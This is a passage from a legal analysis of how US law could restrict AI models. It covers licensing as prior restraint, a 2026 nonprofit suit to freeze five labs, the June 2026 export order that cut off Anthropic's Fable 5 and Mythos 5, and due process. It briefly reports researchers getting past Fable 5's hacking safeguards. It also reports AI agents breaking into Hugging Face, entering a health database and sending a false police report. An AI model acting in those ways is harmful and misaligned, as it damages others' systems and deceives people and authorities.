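
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court.
- The censor must start the court case and prove that the law allows the ban.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Mark and Scher add clear standards for granting or refusing a licence, a requirement from other cases about officials with too much discretion.

The Court later relaxed these rules for licences that do not depend on what the applicant wants to say. In *City of Littleton v. Z. J. Gifts* (2004), an adult bookshop challenged a Colorado city's licensing law for adult businesses. The law set no special deadline for courts to rule on a refusal. The Court agreed that the shop was entitled to a prompt decision by a judge, but held that Colorado's ordinary court procedures could provide one. The city applied fairly objective criteria, such as whether an applicant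 had given false information, and did not judge individual books or films, so a refusal was unlikely to suppress any particular work.

*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) set a looser test for permits that don't depend on content. Chicago required a permit for any gathering of more than 50 people in its parks, and officials had up to 28 days to decide. They turned down some rallies by campaigners for legal marijuana, who argued that the city should have to go to court over each refusal, as the Maryland censors should have done. The justices unanimously disagreed, because soccer players and picnickers needed the same permit as protesters. The city still needed standards precise enough to guide its officials and let a court review their decisions, so Mark and Scher go too far when they write that content-neutral schemes need no procedural safeguards.

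### Does an AI licence depend on content?

The choice between *Freedman* and *Thomas* depends on why an agency may refuse a licence. If the reason concerns the content of speech, the government must provide all of *Freedman*'s safeguards, and its licensing standard must survive strict scrutiny. If the reason is unrelated to content, the government needs to provide only the safeguards in *Thomas*, and courts apply intermediate scrutiny.

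A court could treat an AI licence as content-based or not, depending on how the agency tests the model. The agency might put the model on a copy of a hospital's network and refuse a licence if it breaks in, which would be a judgment about what the model does. It might also ask the model how to make a virus more contagious and refuse a licence because of the answers. That refusal would concern what the model tells people about a particular subject, and courts normally call such a rule content-based. Mark and Scher accept that checks for biological dangers will probably involve judging text by its subject, and they see a "legitimate chance" that a court would treat mandatory safety tests as content-based.

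If courts applied intermediate scrutiny to a hacking test, the government would have comparatively little to prove. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important aims, as Mark and Scher note, so protecting hospitals from cyberattacks would surely qualify.

The virus test is harder to defend. Mark and Scher rely mainly on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on "material support" for designated terrorist groups. The ban applied even to people who wanted to teach two of the groups to settle disputes peacefully, and the government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that preventing a danger can be a compelling aim before the danger materialises, and they argue that publishing a model with dangerous abilities would similarly help terrorists. But the majority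 in *Holder* stressed that the ban covered only help given to the groups or coordinated with them, not independent advocacy. A developer that publishes a model for everyone is not coordinating with terrorists. The case shows that preventing terrorism is a compelling aim, but it gives much less support to a ban on publishing to the general public.

A developer could also object that a supposedly neutral test still changes models' output. Mark and Scher cite research in which training models to write insecure code made them malicious in unrelated conversations, and other work suggesting that safety training can worsen political bias. These side effects probably would not turn a hacking test into a content-based rule, since courts look mainly at a rule's terms and purpose. Mark and Scher contrast safety testing with censorship, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen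 Square protests.

### Licensing models and keeping research secret

Mark and Scher conclude that a licence for releasing models could survive in court, but that a law making AI research secret would face the much harder test from the Pentagon Papers case. A licensing agency would apply published criteria to a model and could test mostly for dangerous conduct, whereas a secrecy law would forbid scientists to publish ideas because of their content. To defend a secrecy law, the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm, which Mark and Scher think it could do only with hard evidence. In September 2025, they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power as the atomic bomb had demonstrated that of nuclear physics.

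Mark and Scher still offer the Atomic Energy Act as a model for a secrecy law. The 1946 Act moved nuclear weapons work from the army to a civilian commission and automatically made weapons data secret, including data from universities and private laboratories. A 1954 revision let scientists share nuclear research with industry and let officials declassify data whose release posed no "undue risk". Congress could write a similar law for AI, with its own definition of secret research and a way to declassify findings. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to act because no agency now has clear authority to make AI research secret or to license models in general.

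The Atomic Energy Act is more useful as a model for drafting a secrecy law than for defending one in court. It shows that Congress can set up such a system, but only Judge Warren's court has tested its born-secret rule against the First Amendment. The Act also covers a narrow subject, whereas a training method that improves a hacking model may equally improve a translation program. A definition broad enough to cover the dangerous AI research would therefore cover much harmless work too. Secrecy would also be harder to enforce for AI. A bomb-maker who has read the secret physics still needs uranium or plutonium, but Mark and Scher admit that AI researchers face lower barriers and that some can work on a personal computer.

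The remark about evidence is now partly out of date, because OpenAI's agents showed that AI systems can do real damage when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in strengthens the case for licensing models that can hack. It adds much less to the case for a secrecy law, because somebody who reads a paper on training methods must still find the computers, data and engineers to build a model. A court would therefore struggle to call the harm from publishing such a paper direct or immediate.

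Mark and Scher are more confident about licensing, but their proposals place the burden of proof on both sides. They want developers to demonstrate that a model is safe, as makers of aircraft and medicines must, yet the safeguards they say a licence needs include a burden on the government to justify each refusal. A content-neutral scheme might leave the burden on the developer, but a content-based one could not, because *Freedman* requires the government to prove its case.

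A licence that depends on clear standards is also hard to defend if the agency can rewrite those standards every few months without consulting anyone. Mark and Scher's proposal could allow this. They argue that AI changes faster than agencies can write rules, so they want Congress to exempt the regulator from ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers the public's comments. Secret test questions make the licence even harder to defend, since a developer who cannot see them has trouble showing whether the agency applied its standard fairly. Congress could reduce these problems by setting the pass mark and the abilities to be tested in the statute, and letting an independent expert check the secret questions.

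### How a 60-day review would fare

In a hypothetical case, Congress requires a licence for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The developer hands over the model, and an agency has 60 days, the same as the longest review in Gottheimer's bill, to test whether it can hack or help with biological weapons. If the agency refuses the licence, the developer may sue. In this example, a judge finds the biological test content-based and applies *Freedman*.

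Sixty days is a fixed period, but it may not be a short one. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days to pass before the city had to go to court. The agency could answer that testing a model may take weeks, whereas a censor can watch a film in two hours. That would be reasonable if the agency has evidence of how long its tests take. The law would also have to state what happens on day 61, because the period would no longer be fixed if the agency could stay silent or restart the clock by asking for more documents.

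The scheme lacks the next safeguard, because it leaves it to the developer to sue. Congress would have to require the agency to file a case before the deadline if it wanted to refuse a licence, and to prove that the model was dangerous.

A judge must then rule promptly. The relaxed approach in *Littleton* might not apply, since the city in that case used criteria unrelated to content. A safer precedent is *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), in which customs officers had seized obscene pictures. The Court upheld the customs law by reading into it deadlines of 14 days for the government to start a case and 60 days for the trial court to decide it.

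Congress could combine these precedents by giving the agency 30 days to test a model and to sue if it wanted to block release, then giving the trial court another 60 days to decide. A developer would wait a month if its model passed and up to 90 days if it failed. The 90 days is longer than under the original scheme, but a judge would have ruled by then. For a new model, the wait would preserve the status quo because the public has never had access to it.

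If the agency tested only for hacking, the government would argue for the standard in *Thomas*. The original 60-day review might then survive, if the agency used precise criteria and developers could quickly bring a refusal before a judge. Congress could license hacking and biological abilities separately, so that a ruling against the biological test left the hacking test in force. It could also give both tests the stronger safeguards from the start, as Vagle's advice on licensing weights would suggest. The agency would then have to prove its case in court every time it refused a model.

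### A suit to freeze five laboratories

Private groups can also ask a court to block models. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) describes a suit that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

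The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had on the day of filing. The other would stop them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

Nagle reports that the suit makes a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, and argues that the companies are creating a public nuisance. That law allows suits over unlawful or unfair business practices. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), the complaint relies on three state policies: developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances, and protecting computers from unauthorised access. The complaint also invokes a California law that bars developers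 from avoiding liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

As evidence, the plaintiffs cite the attack on Hugging Face, incidents in which AI agents allegedly entered a government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia police, and the companies' own warnings. EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable also claims to have moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks. This probably matters because private plaintiffs can sue under the statute only if they have lost money or property.

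As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the suit and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). States are seeking related orders. Florida's request for limits on new OpenAI models was still pending, and eight other states have asked courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

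The freeze could be a prior restraint even though private groups are asking for it, because a judge's order is an act of government. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an injunction that a property broker had won against local residents handing out leaflets about him. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), it described injunctions that forbid communications in advance as classic examples of prior restraint. The plaintiffs cannot avoid the problem by calling the companies a nuisance, since Minnesota used the same label to close Near's newspaper.

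The companies would still have to show that the order restrained speech. *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) helps the nonprofits on this point. New York officials used a nuisance law to close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, and the Court saw no First Amendment problem, since the closure had nothing to do with the books. The order against autonomous AI research resembles that closure because it targets what the systems do. The same would be true of an order against deploying agents that break into other people's computers.

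The order against deploying any more capable system covers much more. It would block the release of a model that writes or translates better than its predecessor, even if the new model is no better at hacking. A judge might treat the order as content-neutral because the plaintiffs do not object to any opinion or topic. But even a content-neutral injunction may burden no more speech than necessary under *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about protests outside an abortion clinic. That test is stricter than the usual one for content-neutral statutes. The companies would argue that the judge could forbid particular dangerous abilities instead. The nonprofits could reply that nobody can reliably predict what a more capable model will be able to do, and the complaint alleges that the companies do not fully understand their own systems.

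That reply gives some reason to block the training of such a model, but less reason to block its release after tests have shown it to be harmless. As EconoTimes describes it, the order includes no test that a developer could pass to get its model released. Mark and Scher warn that, if the First Amendment protects AI, a moratorium on development comes close to a classic prior restraint. The order against autonomous research is more likely to survive a free-speech objection, though the plaintiffs must first persuade the judge that a law about unfair business practices applies to research inside a laboratory.

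## What happened when the United States used export controls to stop access to two models?

In June 2026 the federal government used export law, which normally governs what American companies may send abroad, to cut off access to two AI models. It acted without a licensing statute or a court order. The developer, Anthropic, switched the models off worldwide within hours, and a customer sued. The government withdrew its order after 18 days, and the customer then dropped its case. Lawyers still disagree about whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into its model and gets an answer.

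### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

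Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on the letter. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports a claim from the later lawsuit that the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

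Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The British government's AI Security Institute lost access in the middle of testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not give the facts behind this concern. Anthropic later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find flaws in software.

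Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and the flaws minor. It tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It also warned that applying the same standard to every company would practically stop new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent statutory process. Anthropic was defending its own product when it made these technical claims, though it adds that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found its safeguards extremely strong.

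Reports differ on when access came back. Some said Fable 5 returned around 18 or 19 June with nationality checks, and TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* repeated this. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) published the same claim but withdrew it because Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on 22 June.

The first-hand documents support the later dates. Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Anthropic told Axios that it was still working to restore the approved organisations' access. By 30 June the company reported that a set of American organisations had Mythos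 5 again, so partial access returned between 26 and 30 June.

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick withdrawing the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes Fable 5 slightly less useful than before.

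Under the terms described in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic promised to detect and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane is the law firm that represented the customer in its suit over the order, so its title reflects an advocate's view, but the reservation is quoted from Lutnick. In August a group of senators complained in a letter that the two sides had negotiated out of public view (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

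### The legal theory, step by step

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which includes information that has no physical form. Until June 2026, BIS had applied them to AI almost entirely by regulating the market for advanced chips. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order that stopped access to the two models an unprecedented use of export law because it targeted the mere use of a model.

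Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a written notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. BIS can send such a letter without publishing a draft rule or waiting for comments, and the requirement takes effect immediately. BIS has also used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

The letter rested on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's client briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The regulation 15 C.F.R. 744.22 lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The statute 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

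The regulation concerns a few countries and one kind of user, so it is an odd basis for Lutnick's order, which required a licence for every foreign person in the world. Commerce could answer that a narrower order would be easy to evade, because a Russian intelligence officer could open an account in Canada under a false name. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials real grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

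In a letter on 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the statute's public notice and interagency process, in section 4817(b)(2)(B), before it treated the models as emerging technology. If it had not, they asked what authority it had to skip that process (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

Both provisions apply only if there is an export. This usually means sending or taking something out of the country, but the regulations also cover "deemed exports" inside the United States. A company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a French colleague in the same office, that counts as an export to France. U.S. permanent residents are not foreign persons under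 these rules, although some news reports on the Anthropic order included them.

### Does a prompt and a reply amount to an export?

The deemed-export rule depends on the word "release". *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, doubts that a company releases a model by letting people use it. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

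The essay relies on BIS's own statements. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. BIS has also treated cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines, as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS took this view of remote access to software. All three were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

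Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove a doubt. An agency can change its reading of its own rules, but Commerce would have to explain why the advisory opinions no longer held, and companies have built their businesses on them.

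If the essay is right, Commerce had no authority to stop foreign nationals inside the United States from using the models. Its legal case for stopping users abroad is hardly stronger. The deemed-export rule covers only releases within the country, so the controls would apply to a Canadian working in Canada only if he received an ordinary export. But Anthropic kept the weights on its servers and sent him only text.

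Commerce would likely answer that access to a model gradually gives away its technology through distillation. A rival can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, copying some of the first model's abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this.

The Harvard essay argues, by comparison with ordinary software, that the possibility of distillation should not turn a chat into a release. The regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

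The comparison is good, and in one respect it understates the case against Commerce. Someone who has a copy of a program can take it apart in private, whereas a company that sells access can watch for mass questioning and cut it off. The government can fairly reply that the risk is real, since Anthropic itself says distillation has already happened. That would justify controls on customers who send enormous numbers of questions, but it does little to justify a ban on a lawyer in Toronto who sends ten a day.

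### Weights, answers and access

Rozenshtein thinks Commerce had a plausible legal framework, though he wrote before the letter became public and had to infer its basis. Of the things the government might be controlling, he thinks the weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mainly stop Anthropic's foreign employees from working on the model, including some of the researchers needed to repair its safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick exempted those employees for Mythos 5 only. The restrictions on Fable 5, the model whose safeguards needed repair, lasted until 30 June.

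His more original suggestion is that the model's answers could count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so if Fable 5 explained how to build such software, the explanation itself could qualify. There would then be no need to settle whether the user had received the model, since the explanation clearly reached him.

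This theory avoids the hardest problem in the government's case, but it does not match the order that Lutnick issued. The Harvard essay points out that the letter named the two models, not any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers might help someone develop. An answer that the model has not yet written also looks like the "potential access" that BIS excluded in 2016. The order also blocked answers from Fable 5 that are no use for a cyberattack, such as a recipe or a translation.

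Rozenshtein accepts that to justify a total ban, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so that only a ban on all foreign access could stop the dangerous ones. The two sides disagreed about that factual question.

The theory would strengthen the government's position under export law, but it would also weaken the government's best defence under the First Amendment. An order aimed at the information in a model's answers looks more like a rule about content than an order aimed at the model's hacking ability does.

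Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a proper control in a category it keeps for new technologies, once it has identified the technical features of a model that concern it. Every developer would then know what triggers the requirement. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule had put certain model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule, and in June no category on the list covered Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

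### Published software and informational materials

Even if access to a model is an export, Anthropic had a "plausible out", according to the Harvard essay. Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts software already in wide circulation. The exemption protects free access to information, and requiring a licence would achieve little when anyone can already get the software.

Whether Fable 5 counts as published depends on what the public received. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but they could only use it, not copy it. Commerce could therefore say that Anthropic never published the software. That reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of Commerce's case, which depends on each chat releasing the model's technology, because otherwise there was no export to license. But if each chat does release it, Anthropic had already released it to a very large public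 before 12 June, which looks a lot like publication. Anthropic would have had a much weaker argument for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

The exemption fits open-weight models best, because anyone can download them. Export law may therefore give the government the least power over these models, which it cannot recall once they are released.

Another protection is the Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), which bars the president from using emergency economic powers to control "informational materials" such as books and films. It limits the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a national emergency. The Act might seem a better basis than export law for cutting off remote access to a model, because the Treasury's sanctions on Russia under the Act already cover some cloud services. However, the Export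 Control Reform Act has no equivalent of the Berman Amendment.

The Harvard essay says Fable 5 and its answers are arguably informational materials. But the Treasury's rules protect materials that already exist, and a model writes its answer only after someone asks. A court could decide that the amendment protects a finished book but not a service that writes text on request. The First Amendment decisions on the right to receive information would support the opposite conclusion, since a reader's interest in a text does not depend on when it was written.

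The government would face other problems if it relied on emergency powers. The most relevant emergency order, Executive Order 13873, covers foreign threats to American communications technology. Its drafters had imports in mind, and it requires officials to identify particular countries or persons as foreign adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The Harvard essay concludes that emergency powers would have given the order stopping access to the two models an even weaker legal basis than export law did.

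### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers sued. A source close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company's staff met officials almost daily, and an Anthropic spokesperson thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It sued on 23 June in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. Legion alleged that its Canadian programmers, who work from Canada, had built its product with Fable 5 and lost access to the model overnight, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The company called the damage "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would not wait for it to catch up. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Bloomberg that he sued because the government could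 do the same to another developer such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard.

Legion first had to explain why an order addressed to Anthropic gave it a right to sue. It pointed to its contract, under which it had paid for a licence to use Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the complaint, which invoked three statutes:

- **Export Control Reform Act.** Legion claimed that the order went beyond the powers Congress gave Commerce. Its main argument was the one about release: a company that lets people use a model through the cloud does not export it.
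- **International Emergency Economic Powers Act.** Legion claimed that the order exceeded this Act too, and argued that the Berman Amendment protects Fable 5 and its answers as informational materials. Mayer Brown does not list the Act among the letter's legal grounds, so this claim would have mattered mainly if the government had fallen back on emergency powers.
- **Administrative Procedure Act.** This is the general law under which courts set aside unlawful decisions by federal agencies. Legion claimed that the order broke it, though Congress has limited court review of export orders.

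Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order during the case. The Commerce Department and the White House did not comment, and by 24 June the government had not responded in court, according to The Next Web. Lutnick withdrew the controls six days later.

Legion then dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published on 31 July by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The company could have tried to continue, because American courts do not always let a defendant end a case by voluntarily stopping the challenged conduct, and Lutnick had kept the right to resume it. But Legion had its model back, and a start-up has little reason to pay for a test case. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether export law covers access to a model, and the government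 can rely on the same theory again.

### The speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that challenged export controls on encryption in the 1990s, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional problem. People need good software tools to speak and organise, it says, so a government that takes away the best ones restricts expression. EFF also objects that the Commerce Department acted alone, without clear standards, and did not restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. It suspects the government was again trying to punish Anthropic, which was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

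The encryption cases support this argument less than EFF suggests. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish source code that other programmers could read. Anthropic never wanted to publish Fable 5's code or weights, so the order did not stop anyone from sharing them. Neither case left a binding precedent against the export rules.

EFF has a better argument on behalf of users. Millions of people who had nothing to do with hacking lost a tool for writing and research, and they could invoke the right to receive information recognized in *Lamont*. A judge would probably still apply intermediate scrutiny at most, as the Supreme Court did for TikTok's users. The order could fail even that test, since it shut off a general-purpose model because of one of its abilities.

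The lack of standards is a separate weakness. Under *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*, even a permit scheme that ignores content needs criteria precise enough to guide officials. Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but a week later members of Congress were still asking what criteria he would use to grant one. Lutnick's letter of 30 June also gives no criteria for reimposing the controls, according to Spencer Fane.

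### The case for the order

The best defence of the export controls starts with Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. A report that someone had bypassed them would alarm any responsible official, who could not have known that evening whether the gap was small.

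Rozenshtein reports the government's account, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the weakness, and that officials asked the company to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, and the administration turned to export controls as a last resort. If that is accurate, the company had a chance to act before the letter arrived. Officials also had no statute that let them order a recall directly, so they used one that at least dealt with dangerous technology and foreign adversaries. The order was also reversible, and Commerce first let selected defenders use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls once Anthropic had improved its safeguards.

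EFF replies that the models weren't dangerous enough to justify special treatment, since other companies were close behind. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also said in an open letter that the threat was overstated. EFF cites leading experts who warned that the shutdown took the best tools away from people who repair software. Anthropic's comparison tests support the view that the threat was overstated with respect to the Amazon report, because they show that weaker models could find the same flaws. They don't show that Fable 5's safeguards would have withstood a more determined attack.

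The defence is therefore stronger for the first few days than for the whole order. On 12 June officials had an alarming report and little time, and a short suspension would have let engineers check it. Lutnick instead imposed the licence requirement on all foreigners worldwide "until further notice", and did not give the company the evidence in writing. Limiting the order to hacking would not have helped if Commerce distrusted the filters that separate hacking from ordinary work. But a deadline would have constrained the government very little, because it could have renewed the order if the tests had gone badly.

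## What procedure is owed to someone who loses a model?

Procedural due process concerns how the government takes something away, so a developer can invoke it even if no court treats a model as speech. It protects only "life, liberty, or property", so judges first ask whether the person had a protected interest in one of these. If not, the claim fails, however unfairly officials behaved. Otherwise, judges ask what procedure the government owed.

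### Does a developer have a right to release a model?

In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university in Wisconsin declined to renew professor David Roth's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that Roth had no property interest in a second year because he had only hoped for one. A property interest requires a "legitimate claim of entitlement", which usually comes from a statute or a contract.

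Mark and Scher apply this rule to a future licensing system for AI. They doubt a court would find a protected interest in a model that doesn't exist yet, but they expect developers to argue that they gained such an interest by spending heavily on its design. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to state what a developer may expect before, during and after licensing, and to require approval from as early as the planning stage. They would also let licences lapse unless renewed, so nobody gains an indefinite entitlement.

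A licence with a fixed term would still protect its holder until it expired. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended uninsured drivers' licences after an accident unless they put up money to cover possible claims. The Supreme Court required the state to first hold a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable. A regulator would also have to hold a hearing before withdrawing an AI licence mid-term, except in an emergency.

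*Roth* fits less well today because no federal statute requires a licence to release a model. Roth wanted a benefit from the state, whereas a developer that has trained a model already owns the code and the trade secrets in the weights and can sell access without permission. An order to stop selling access takes away the use of its own property.

The government has a stronger defense when its order restricts exports. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court wrote that nobody has a vested right to foreign trade that could limit Congress's power over it. An order that only stopped sales abroad might therefore take nothing that the Due Process Clause protects. The June 2026 order against Anthropic also covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own staff, so this defense would not fully answer a challenge to that order.

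A developer has a stronger claim if it has already released the model, as a dispute about wind farms suggests. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy installation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, restricted access to the sites and stopped construction. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

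The trial court held that Ralls had no protected interest, because it had bought the companies knowing that the president might object and had not asked for clearance first. In July 2014 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed. Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, explains that timing decided this point, because Ralls's property rights had fully vested when it completed the purchase. Ralls had not waived those rights, since the committee's rules let buyers file before or after a deal.

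Anthropic was in a similar position on 12 June. It had released Fable 5 three days earlier, no law had required it to seek approval, and customers were already paying. But a rule that protects released models better than unreleased ones gives developers a reason to rush their releases. Similarly, Wakeman expected some companies to complete their deals before filing with CFIUS, to gain the property interest that had helped Ralls. If an AI developer rushed to publish a model's weights, nobody could undo the release. Congress could remove the incentive to rush by guaranteeing a hearing whether or not the developer has released the model.

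### Does a paying customer have a claim?

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex. Contract rights can count as property, but *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980) would still have been an obstacle for Legion. In that case, officials withdrew a nursing home's certification for public funding, and the residents demanded a hearing before they had to move. The Supreme Court ruled that they were not owed one, because the officials had acted against the home and the residents' hardship was an indirect result.

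The Commerce Department likewise addressed its order to Anthropic, not to Legion. Legion could reply that the order expressly forbade Anthropic to serve foreign persons, including Legion's Canadian programmers. But those programmers worked from Canada, and the Supreme Court wrote in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. Legion itself is American and could claim constitutional rights, but its loss was less direct.

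A customer is better off arguing that the government exceeded its powers. That claim requires a real injury that a court can remedy, but not a protected property interest. Legion seems to have taken this approach, since all the claims in MLex's summary rest on statutes.

### Weighing an order without notice

Once a claimant has a protected interest, courts decide what procedure it deserves by the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received federal disability payments since 1968. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire about his health, and the state agency that monitored his condition concluded that he was no longer disabled. It gave him its reasons and let him answer in writing. Eldridge argued that he should have had a full hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court disagreed, since he could have that hearing afterwards and would receive back pay if he won.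 Ballotpedia's *Mathews v. Eldridge* credits the case with a test of three factors:

- how much the private interest matters to the person who loses it;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help;
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay that those safeguards would bring.

Anthropic's private interest in its two models was large but mainly financial. Eldridge lost income that he lived on, and the Court still let the government stop his benefits before a hearing. But Eldridge would have got his money back if he won, whereas a developer has no obvious way to recover lost sales. Mark and Scher mention that the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause might require compensation for a blocked model, but they do not analyse this.

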